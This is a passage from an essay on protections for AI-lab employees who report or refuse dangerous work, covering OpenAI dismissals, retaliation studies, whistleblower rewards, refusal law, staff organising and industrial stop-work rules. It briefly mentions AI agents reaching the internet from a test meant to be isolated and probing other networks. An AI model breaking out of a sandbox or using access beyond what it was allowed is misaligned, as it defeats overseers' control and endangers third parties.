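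Taking the same concerns to California's Attorney General would have avoided the problem with the recipient. He might well have welcomed them, since in his November suit he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### What followed

The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. They denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated with board members and top executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to bring in outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

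OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi points out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is better evidence. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood on its premises. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would cut off the evaluators, but it did not, though METR said the company redacted some of the findings METR could share.

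Anthropic has been clearer with its staff about outside evaluators. When it agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like that of employees, it said its employees should share information with them, except for a few categories such as the design of its models. Under a rule like that, an employee knows what she may discuss before she starts a conversation. The rule also excludes the subject on which the OpenAI researchers most wanted outside scrutiny.

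Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff still do not know what the three did wrong. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

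Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to send the company a demand for transparency, Common Dreams reported. He does not seem to have published the demand. The three do not appear to have sued or filed a labour complaint by early December. They would have until 1 October 2027 to go to the state's Labor Commissioner, or until 1 October 2029 to sue under section 1102.5.

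### Ryan Beiermeister and Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. She had warned that the mode would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), in which the campaign group Demand Progress summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting.

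Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she calls "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Anonymous sources described her opposition to the launch, but that does not show that it caused her dismissal. An advisory council on wellbeing at OpenAI had also asked the company to reconsider the mode.

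Her general objection to the launch was probably not a protected disclosure, because a company may lawfully sell a product that one of its executives thinks is harmful. Her warning about child exploitation is more likely to be protected under section 1102.5, if she reasonably believed that weak safeguards would lead OpenAI to break the law. OpenAI's defence would then depend on how well it had investigated the colleague's complaint and whether it had dismissed other executives over similar complaints.

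Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, after an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

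In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave another reason for his dismissal. He said he had sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said the company had reprimanded him for it and later told him the memo was why it had fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

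If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the memo contributed to his dismissal. He might still have lost in court, because weak security did not necessarily break any law in 2024 and SB 53 did not yet exist. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers security lapses, so it would protect an employee who wrote this kind of memo.

These disputes all come from OpenAI and concern people who lost their jobs. Nobody has counted the employees who raised a serious concern there and stayed, so the cases cannot show how risky it is to report at OpenAI.

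### How often employers retaliate

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for patterns in whistleblowing in other fields. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, then researched each one using news reports, interviews and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Slightly over half involve businesses, and most of the rest involve governments.

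| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First reported inside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 83% |

Beri and Baker give ranges because information was missing for some cases. They counted none of these cases as fitting the description to get the lower figure, and all of them to get the higher one.

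Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but nearly all eventually reported outside it. This fits the common picture of an employee who tells her manager, sees no result and then takes the report outside. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40% of cases, about as often as fear of retaliation.

The sample is poorly suited to estimating an employee's own risk, because all 30 reports eventually succeeded and became well known. It leaves out problems that a manager quietly fixed, and retaliation may itself make a case newsworthy, so the true rate of retaliation could be much lower. But it also leaves out people whose employers silenced them through retaliation before anyone heard of them, which could make the true rate higher. The study has no failed reports for comparison, so it can't show whether reporting outside the company or staying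 anonymous makes success more likely. Beri and Baker think the low figure for anonymity is partly due to the sampling, since an anonymous source makes a less memorable story.

The sample is also small. Even if it were a random selection of all whistleblowers, a retaliation rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied a larger set of cases, 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17% of them to light. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had had their responsibilities significantly changed. This suggests that Beri and Baker's figure is not a fluke but, like theirs, the study leaves out reports that never became public.

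Surveys of ordinary workers avoid that problem but have others. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that 44% of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2017 said they had experienced retaliation. In 2020 the figure was 79%. Employers probably did not become that much harsher in three years, so the figures may depend heavily on who answers and on what they count as retaliation, which could range from being snubbed by colleagues to the much more serious harm of being dismissed.

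Together, the studies justify planning for retaliation before reporting anything serious, but they don't support giving an individual lab employee a specific estimate, such as a 60% chance. Her odds probably depend more on whether her report embarrasses somebody powerful, which none of these figures measure.

### Paying people who report

Governments can also offset the risk of reporting by paying whistleblowers. The usual model is the SEC's program, which awards 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected. Beri and Baker recommend something similar for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage, because lab employees may be giving up very lucrative careers. They would keep the reward below the fine, since otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and share the profit.

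Financial rewards seem to increase reporting. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the government, which pays for much of American health care. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. Health care may differ from those industries in other ways, but the gap is large.

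The usual worry about rewards is that they attract weak or self-interested claims. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. This ratio understates how many tips were useful, because cases take years and many useful tips never lead to a large fine. But staff have to read every tip, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 is far too small. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to honest companies as long as the agency rarely acts on them. That is true of fines, but companies still spend time and money on investigations that clear them.

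Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos provided better evidence in a 2021 study of False Claims Act lawsuits. They found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of the cases and a larger share ended in settlements. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

Self-interest is not necessarily a problem either, because an employee's logs can be accurate even if the motive for sharing them is selfish. At least 87% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers seemed to have some moral motive, and at least 27% had a financial one. Some economists fear that payment might weaken moral motives, but experiments on this have had mixed results.

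In AI, paying whistleblowers a percentage of the fine also carries a more specific danger, because it gives them a reason to wait. If an employee reports a weakness in May, there may be no fine to share, but the fine might be large if the employee waits until after an attack in July. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower unreasonably delayed reporting, and an award programme for AI would need at least that rule.

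The size of the fine is also a problem. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10% to 30% for a single violation would be at most $300,000. The engineer had an assumed $3 million in vested equity, and a reward would match that only if OpenAI paid a fine of $10 million to $30 million. Connecticut's law caps penalties at $1,000 per violation, so she might get $300 under it.

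An employee whose reward is a percentage of the fine would get nothing if the danger broke no law, because there would be no fine. These are also the cases where the law protects employees least. Legislators could instead offer a fixed payment for a report that leads a company to fix a serious danger, much as software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. An agency would have to judge how serious the danger was, which is harder than calculating a share of a fine, but the employee would have a reason to report before anybody was hurt.

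## When an employee may already refuse to work

American law protects a worker who refuses a task that could kill or seriously injure her. It rarely protects someone who refuses because the task endangers other people, which is the usual worry at an AI lab. Employees who refuse together have wider rights, but mainly when they are protesting their own working conditions. Being hard to replace probably protects some lab researchers more than any of these rules do.

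### Tasks that could injure the worker

The basic federal rule is a regulation under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), breaks it into five conditions:

1. The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. She refuses in good faith.
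3. She has no reasonable alternative, such as a safer way to do the task.
4. There is too little time to remove the danger through the normal enforcement channels.
5. Where possible, she has asked her employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

A worker does not have to call OSHA before refusing if there is no time. Garrahan describes a labourer who refused to drive a forklift, saying nobody had trained him to use one. His employer fired him about ten minutes later. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he had not called the agency, without checking whether he could have. In its 2014 financial year, OSHA closed 165 complaints because it judged that the refusal did not qualify for protection. Garrahan warned that staff often made this judgment without enough evidence.

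The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell were maintenance workers at an appliance factory in Ohio, and did part of their work on a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974 a colleague fell through the screen and died. The two men complained to the maintenance superintendent and then to the safety director, and Deemer called OSHA. The next night their foreman told them to work on an old section of the screen, although the company had just forbidden staff to step on it. They refused, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands.

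The court unanimously upheld the regulation, but described the right it gives workers as narrow. Workers may keep themselves out of danger, but may not order the employer to fix the hazard or clear other people from the area. A worker who refuses can still lose her job if a court later decides that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith. The court left open whether Whirlpool owed the two men their six hours' pay.

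### Why a danger to the public usually falls outside the rule

According to OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, the person refusing must be the one who would be exposed to the hazard. Suppose the engineer's manager asks her to restart one of the tests. She would do it from a desk, in no physical danger, so the regulation would not protect her if she refused.

The regulation concerns hazardous conditions at the workplace, so she would struggle to argue that it covers an AI catastrophe that would kill her along with everyone else. A judge would want a danger of death that a reasonable person in her position would have recognised that day. The risk that agents might break into another company's servers falls far short of that standard.

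When Congress passed the 1970 act, it was wary of giving anyone the power to interrupt a business. It rejected a proposal to let Labor Department officials temporarily shut down a dangerous plant without a court order, so it probably did not intend to let employees refuse work over risks to outsiders. The lack of such a right matters less in industries where another regulator protects the public, but AI often has no regulator with the power to intervene before a test starts.

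An employee's complaints before a refusal might be protected even if the refusal is not. Garrahan told OSHA staff to examine the complaints separately, because an employer may say it fired someone for disobedience when the real reason was her complaints. Employees therefore have a good reason to object in writing before refusing.

### California's protection for refusing to break the law

California Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects reports of illegal conduct, also forbids employers to punish an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. This protection applies even if nobody is in danger and the employee did not ask for a correction first.

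According to Justia's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection*, a copy of California's standard jury instructions, an employee who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it would actually violate the law. An employee who reports the activity needs only a reasonable belief that it is illegal. If the engineer reasonably but mistakenly believes that a test is illegal, she could therefore be protected for saying so in an email but not for refusing to run it.

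If the Attorney General wins his suit against OpenAI, it will be much easier to argue that restarting the tests broke California law. If he loses, the employee's refusal might not be protected, however sensible it seemed in July. She would be safer if she first wrote to her manager, naming the law she thought the tests would break, and then offered to do other work that day.

California's separate rule on unsafe work, Labor Code section 6311, covers hazards to the worker and her fellow employees. It does not mention the public either.

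### Truck drivers, seamen and railway workers

Congress has gone further in transport, where a faulty machine can kill strangers. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a trucking company may not punish a driver for refusing to operate a vehicle if he reasonably fears that its condition could cause serious injury "to the employee or the public". He must first have asked the company to correct the problem. He can also refuse if driving would break a federal safety rule. The law also covers mechanics, freight handlers and self-employed drivers. A worker who wins a case under it can get his job back with back pay, and up to $250,000 in punitive damages.

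OSHA lists a similar right for seamen, who may refuse duties that could seriously injure themselves, other seamen or the public.

The railway law in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* protects employees who refuse to work when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but it does not specify who must be in danger. It also protects people responsible for inspecting or repairing track and safety equipment if they refuse to authorise its use. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI lab, where an evaluator might refuse to sign off a model that had failed a safety test.

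Agents have already reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated, which weakens an employer's possible objection that a faulty sandbox is harder to recognise than faulty brakes. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who provide information but not people who refuse a task. Congress could fill that gap by adapting the clause that protects truck drivers who refuse to drive unsafe vehicles.

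### Serious and imminent danger in Britain and the European Union

British law is more generous on this point. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who leave or stay away from their workplace because of a danger that they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent, and that they could not reasonably be expected to avert. It also protects workers who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from such a danger. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" included the public, in the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat.

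A Google DeepMind engineer in London who refused to restart a test could therefore make an argument that her counterpart in San Francisco could not. She would still have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent. That would be hard if she feared only the theft of code, and easier if she had logs of agents probing a hospital's network.

The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety protects workers who leave a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. It also requires employers to ensure that workers can take appropriate steps when there is a serious and imminent danger to their own or other people's safety and they cannot reach their supervisor. Workers who take such steps must not suffer for it unless they were careless or negligent. Like the Whistleblower Directive, the framework directive depends on national laws.

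| Rule | Whose danger counts | Would it protect the engineer if she refused to restart the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety regulation | The worker's own | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Nobody need be in danger | Only if the test would actually have broken a law |
| California Labor Code 6311 | The worker and fellow employees | No |
| Truck drivers' law | The worker or the public | No, because she does not work in trucking |
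| Railway law | Not specified | No, because she does not work on a railway |
| UK Employment Rights Act | The worker or other people | Not in San Francisco; possibly in London |
| EU framework directive | The worker; other people if no supervisor is available | Not in San Francisco; possibly in Dublin, depending on Irish law |

### Refusing together

American employees have more freedom to stop work if they act as a group. The National Labor Relations Act protects union and non-union employees who engage in concerted activity, which generally means action by two or more employees over their working conditions.

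In January 1959, seven machinists at a Baltimore aluminium company walked out because the furnace had broken down and their shop was too cold to work in. The company fired them. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with the machinists and held that it did not matter whether walking out was reasonable. This rule protects workers much better than the safety regulation, under which a worker who misjudges the danger can lose her protection.

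Another statute, section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, says that stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" is not a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in the Whirlpool case that this creates an exception to a union's promise not to strike. The section adds little at American AI labs because their staff generally have no union contract with such a promise, and because it concerns dangers at the place of employment.

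The right to act together has several limits that could catch lab employees out.

Supervisors have no protection. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out that the test is whether someone can use independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline or direct others, not whether they are called a team lead. The courts also exclude managers who set company policy, and these might include some senior researchers who decide what the lab builds.

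The law generally protects employees who stop work altogether, but not those who stay on full pay and decline the tasks they dislike. If the engineer and a colleague refused only to restart the test, OpenAI could call it a partial strike. They might have better protection if they went home, which is strange because declining one dangerous task does the company less harm.

The main obstacle is usually the subject of the protest. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because it found that they were acting out of concern for the residents rather than about their own working conditions. A researcher who walks out because a model might harm the public is in much the same position. In 1953 the Supreme Court also let a television station fire technicians who had handed out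 leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their dispute over working terms.

### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that safety-minded staff who stay at AI companies should organise. He thinks they can do this without an official union, which requires either the employer's agreement or a majority in a secret ballot. Two employees calling themselves the "OpenAI Safety Union" or a research council would already have the right to plan and make demands together.

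Such a group could press a company to keep its promises, for instance by demanding that it admit independent evaluators by a certain date. It could ask how much computing power goes to safety research, or resist unfair dismissals like those he believes OpenAI carried out in October. He also thinks an organised staff would help well-meaning executives, because outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise if employees could protest when it was broken.

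Alexander acknowledges that the law requires a demand to be linked to working conditions, but argues that many safety issues are, including whistleblower protections, audits and the staffing of safety teams. He suggests starting with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs. If a demand has no such link, he says, staff can strike anyway and rely on being nearly irreplaceable.

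He is right about some of these demands, but audits are a doubtful example. An audit examines the model or the company and does little for the pay or safety of the staff. A demand that staff be free to talk to auditors without punishment is much more closely tied to working conditions, because it concerns discipline. The table's estimates are rough because there is little case law on demands like these.

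| Demand | Link to the staff's own conditions | Likely protection for a walkout |
|---|---|---|
| Keep vested equity after raising a concern | Pay | Strong |
| Stop recording employees' keystrokes to train AI | Monitoring at work | Strong |
| Hire more people for an overworked safety team | Workload | Fairly strong |
| Limit the automation of researchers' jobs | Job security | Fairly strong |
| Let staff talk to auditors | Discipline | Fairly strong |
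| Have outsiders audit every model | Slight | Weak |
| Avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning | Slight | Weak |
| End military contracts | Slight | Weak |

More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's collection of their computer use, including keystrokes, as training data (Bansal 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). Their objection is a much easier case legally than a demand to slow down AI.

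Alexander concedes that the end of the world probably would not count as an issue of working conditions, even though it would harm employees too, because the harm would have to fall on them more than on everybody else.

### Whether scarce skills protect staff better than the law

Alexander argues on practical grounds that a lab will not fire dozens of researchers who are each worth tens of millions of dollars. The law usually lets an employer permanently replace people who strike over working conditions, but a lab would struggle to find replacements.

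This is plausible for a large group but less reassuring for a small one, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a single day. Safety staff may also be easier to lose than the people who train the models, because a company can release a product without them. Infrastructure engineers are somewhere in between, and two who refused to restart a test would have little of the leverage Alexander describes.

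Scarcity also helps researchers only while it lasts. Alexander thinks AI could start making them obsolete in 2027. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the journalist Lovely expects this to take longer than the most aggressive forecasts suggest, but agrees that researchers will lose their leverage once AI can do their jobs. A legal right to refuse would not depend on scarcity, but it would be of little use to someone the company no longer employed.

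### Agreements between staff at different companies

A lab that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. If the labs agree to slow down together, they risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. The Irish Times reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have worried about this.

Alexander believes employees could get round the problem by making agreements across companies. Suppose Sam Altman tells his researchers that they must build a model with less readable reasoning because Anthropic will otherwise build one first. The OpenAI group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike against such a model. If both groups agreed to strike, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first. Alexander acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could still go ahead, but he hopes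 governments could build on the deal.

Antitrust law treats workers more leniently than companies. Under a line of cases beginning in 1941, a labour group is exempt if it acts in its own interest and does not combine with outsiders such as employers. An agreement to protect researchers' jobs would therefore fit the exemption better than an agreement to protect humanity.

Involving the executives would be riskier. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one set of employers to impose a wage scale on others. A court might see a similar problem if Altman had encouraged his staff to call Anthropic. Alexander says his example may be borderline legal and that a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives would make it worse. He would welcome borderline cases anyway, because he expects any penalties to be weak and the lawsuits to take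 a long time.

That treats other people's risks rather lightly. Antitrust plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and some violations are crimes. Prosecutors may well not want to charge researchers who were trying to prevent a disaster, but anyone who plans to coordinate with a rival's staff should see a lawyer first.

According to Alexander, Pamela Mishkin's Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports employees who want to organise and is looking into other ways to support them. When Mishkin announced the coalition, she urged people who stay in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

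### A conditional pledge to stop

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to address the problem that nobody wants to stop alone. Each researcher would promise to stop work on improving AI models for a set number of months, but only if a minimum number of employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. The labs listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal leaves open the length of the pause and the minimum number of employees, and suggests surveying staff first to find out what they would sign.

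Researchers would sign with their real names, which would stay secret until enough people had joined. A website would show the running total for each lab without naming the lab. Even a pledge that never took effect might carry more weight than another open letter, because signatories would be offering to give something up.

The requirement that every lab take part is a serious weakness of the pledge. If the minimum were 100 people per lab, and 300 signed at each of six labs but only 40 at DeepSeek, the pledge would have 1,840 signatories and would still not take effect. The proposal notes that Chinese researchers may face worse consequences than losing their jobs, and raises the question of whether the idea could work without them. But if the pledge left them out, some Western researchers might refuse to sign for fear of giving China the lead.

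Secrecy is also hard to guarantee. The website would have to check that each person works at a lab, and the proposal identifies no way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer would notice. Some researchers in the United States hold H-1B visas and would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

The law would not do much to protect employees who stop work to slow AI for everyone's safety, because such a stoppage has only a weak link to their working conditions. The proposal would let employees take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. In the United States, the last option looks like a partial strike, which the law generally does not protect, unless the employer agrees to it.

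### What protests at Google have achieved

Google has the longest record of such protests among the AI companies, but these protests seem to have become less effective. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

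Lovely writes that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 employees signed a letter against letting the Pentagon use Google's models for classified work. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* reports that Google made the deal anyway and said it was "proud" to support national security.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because far fewer people signed in 2026. Google's competitors had also accepted similar deals, so refusing would have put it at a greater disadvantage. The earlier victory was also incomplete, since Palantir took over the Maven work. But the 2024 firings suggest that Google has become less willing to tolerate protest.

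Staff at Google DeepMind in London have turned to unions instead. In May 2026, 98% of existing union members there who voted in a ballot backed a bid for recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google pointed out to Fortune (2026) that this was not a vote of its staff in general. It then declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports.

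The talks did not satisfy the staff. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which resolves recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

DeepMind staff want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), management says staff may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Google has a point, because compulsory union recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. But it could agree to discuss more, and the staff hope the prospect of losing them will persuade it to.

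Some employees have considered "research strikes", in which they would quietly avoid work that significantly improves products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant, while still making minor updates. This would be legally risky because a secret slowdown meets none of the conditions under which British law protects strikers from dismissal. Their union must have followed the rules on ballots and notice, and the dispute must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment.

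Public pressure has had more effect on contracts. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military work, published an employment agreement that forbade staff from ever criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now considering changing those terms in existing contracts too. A right of moral refusal would be a larger concession, although Google could still give the project to somebody else.

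## How stop-work authority operates in other industries

Offshore oil rigs, refineries, nuclear laboratories and car factories let ordinary workers halt a dangerous or faulty job. Workers at some sites use this authority every day and at others hardly ever. It tends to work where stopping loses little time or money and help comes quickly. On the oil rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, everyone had a formal duty to interrupt a dangerous operation, but nobody did so on the day an explosion killed 11 people.

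### Who may stop the work, and who may restart it

Since 2013, a federal rule has required companies that drill for oil and gas in US waters to give stop-work authority to everyone on a facility, including contractors. The rule is part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. Suppose a contracted welder smells gas near a job:

1. He may stop the work if he sees an "imminent risk or danger", which means anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. He may also just decline his own part in it.
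2. Anyone he tells to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way.
3. One designated person on the facility has "ultimate work authority" and decides when the danger is over. The company must record the decision to restart in writing.
4. The company's procedures must let the welder do all this "without fear of reprisal".

The word "imminent" is slightly misleading, because the definition depends on how bad the harm could be, not how soon it might come. The person who decides whether to restart work does not need the welder's agreement. If the company fires the welder anyway, the regulator can penalise it for running a poor safety programme, but the rule gives him no way to get his job back.

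A Department of Energy rule covers the contractors that run sites such as the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*, a worker may stop work if she discovers that employees face imminent danger or another serious hazard. She must follow the site's approved procedures and act in a "justifiable and responsible manner", a condition that a manager who disagrees with the halt could use against her. Management's corresponding duty, in the same code's *Specific Program Requirements*, concerns hazards "to workers", so a worker who feared only for people in a nearby town probably could not rely on the rule.

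California's 2017 rule for oil refineries gives workers different stop-work powers depending on their jobs. The United Steelworkers, which represents many refinery workers, includes the text in its guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022). Any employee or contractor may refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury, and may recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit. That operator can shut down all or part of the unit without asking management. The refinery must record every recommendation and shutdown, which makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody raised the problem.

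Toyota's stop cord, called an andon cord, is much easier to use because pulling it is a request for help. In the company's own account, described in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker who notices a problem pulls a rope, a lamp lights up, and a supervisor rushes to the station. The line keeps moving until the next "fixed position", where one cycle of work ends. This gives the supervisor perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to solve the problem, according to Lean Blog (2026). If the supervisor solves it in time, the line never stops. Workers also pull the cord when they are short of parts or need help, so they do not have to prove there is a danger.

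Some union contracts specify what happens to a worker who stops a job unnecessarily, which the federal rules barely address. Under a 2021 agreement at Delaware City Refining, the worker and any affected colleagues lose no pay, seniority or benefits, even if there turns out to have been no danger. If the worker and her supervisor cannot settle the matter, it goes to the department manager and the president of the local union, who report to the refinery manager.

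At the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs, the union can take a disagreement directly to an arbitrator, and the employee stays off the job in the meantime. The company may not discipline anyone who acted in good faith, but it must make up lost earnings only if the danger was real. An employee who is unsure therefore risks losing some pay.

Unlike an ordinary right to refuse, the United Steelworkers' model process would also bar managers from giving the job to someone more willing until the company, the union and the worker had resolved the problem.

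| System | Who may stop work | Ground | Who decides on the restart | Protection for the person who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore rule | Everyone, including contractors | Possible death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The person with ultimate work authority | Company procedures must rule out reprisals |
| Department of Energy rule | Workers at contractor-run sites | Imminent danger or another serious hazard to workers | Depends on the site's procedures | No reprisals if the halt was justifiable and responsible |
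| California refinery rule | The operator in charge; others may recommend it | A hazard that could cause a major incident, death or serious injury | Not specified in the stop-work clause | Written records of recommendations and shutdowns |
| Toyota's cord | Anyone on the line | Any problem | Usually no restart is needed | Company custom |
| Delaware City Refining contract | Any employee | Good-faith belief that the work is unsafe or breaks a safety rule | Management, after consulting the union | No loss of pay, even if she was wrong |
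| Cleveland-Cliffs contract | The employee, for her own job | Unsafe conditions | An arbitrator, if the two sides disagree | No discipline if she acted in good faith |

### How often workers use the authority

Workers at one Toyota plant pulled the andon cord about 2,000 times a week, compared with about twice a week at a Ford plant, according to a 2007 BBC report cited in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012). Gemba Academy, a training company, puts the figure for Toyota's Kentucky plant at 5,000 pulls a day, or 2.5 for every vehicle. The two Toyota counts may come from different plants or years, but both are far higher than Ford's.

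Besides copying the cord, Ford worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and trained team leaders to respond when somebody pulled it. A new plant is unlikely to have had so few problems that workers needed to pull the cord only twice a week. A report quoted in Lean Blog (2007) blamed the low number on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

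The most detailed figures on stop-work authority in other industries come from a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a training and consulting firm. It covered more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, and two-thirds of the employees worked in oil and gas services, according to Drilling Contractor (2011). Of those surveyed, 97% said that company policy let them stop unsafe work. But they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw, the firm's consultants report in EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011). In about a fifth of those cases, the other person carried on. So out of 100 unsafe acts they saw, workers would have challenged 39 and stopped about 31, some of them only briefly.

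These figures come from people's memories of their own behaviour, which are probably flattering. The RAD Group also has an interest in finding that workers need training. "Stepping in" can be as minor as telling a colleague to put on his goggles, so the share of workers who would halt a whole operation may be much lower.

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) studied a water company for three months for *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* and found that stopping was far more routine there. One researcher rode along with six repair crews, ten workers in all. Workers who drove out alone handed some or all of the work to another crew on nearly half their jobs. They did so because they lacked the right tools, needed more people or were near the end of a shift, and nobody asked them to justify it. Safety checklists had little effect. Only one halt involved a checklist requirement,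 when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer.

The study counted any job that a crew did not finish as planned, so many of these halts had little to do with danger. But the workers thought of stopping as passing a job to somebody better equipped to do it, not as an act of courage or even a safety decision. Havinga and colleagues suggest that companies could encourage stopping by giving crews other ways to get a job done, which may be more useful than training them to be assertive.

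### Why workers let a dangerous job continue

Fear of punishment is an obvious reason workers might not refuse unsafe work. *Power and Voice at Work* (2021), by NELP and the Worker Institute at Cornell, describes a survey in which 47% of workers in New York and 37% in the rest of the United States said possible retaliation could stop them from doing so.

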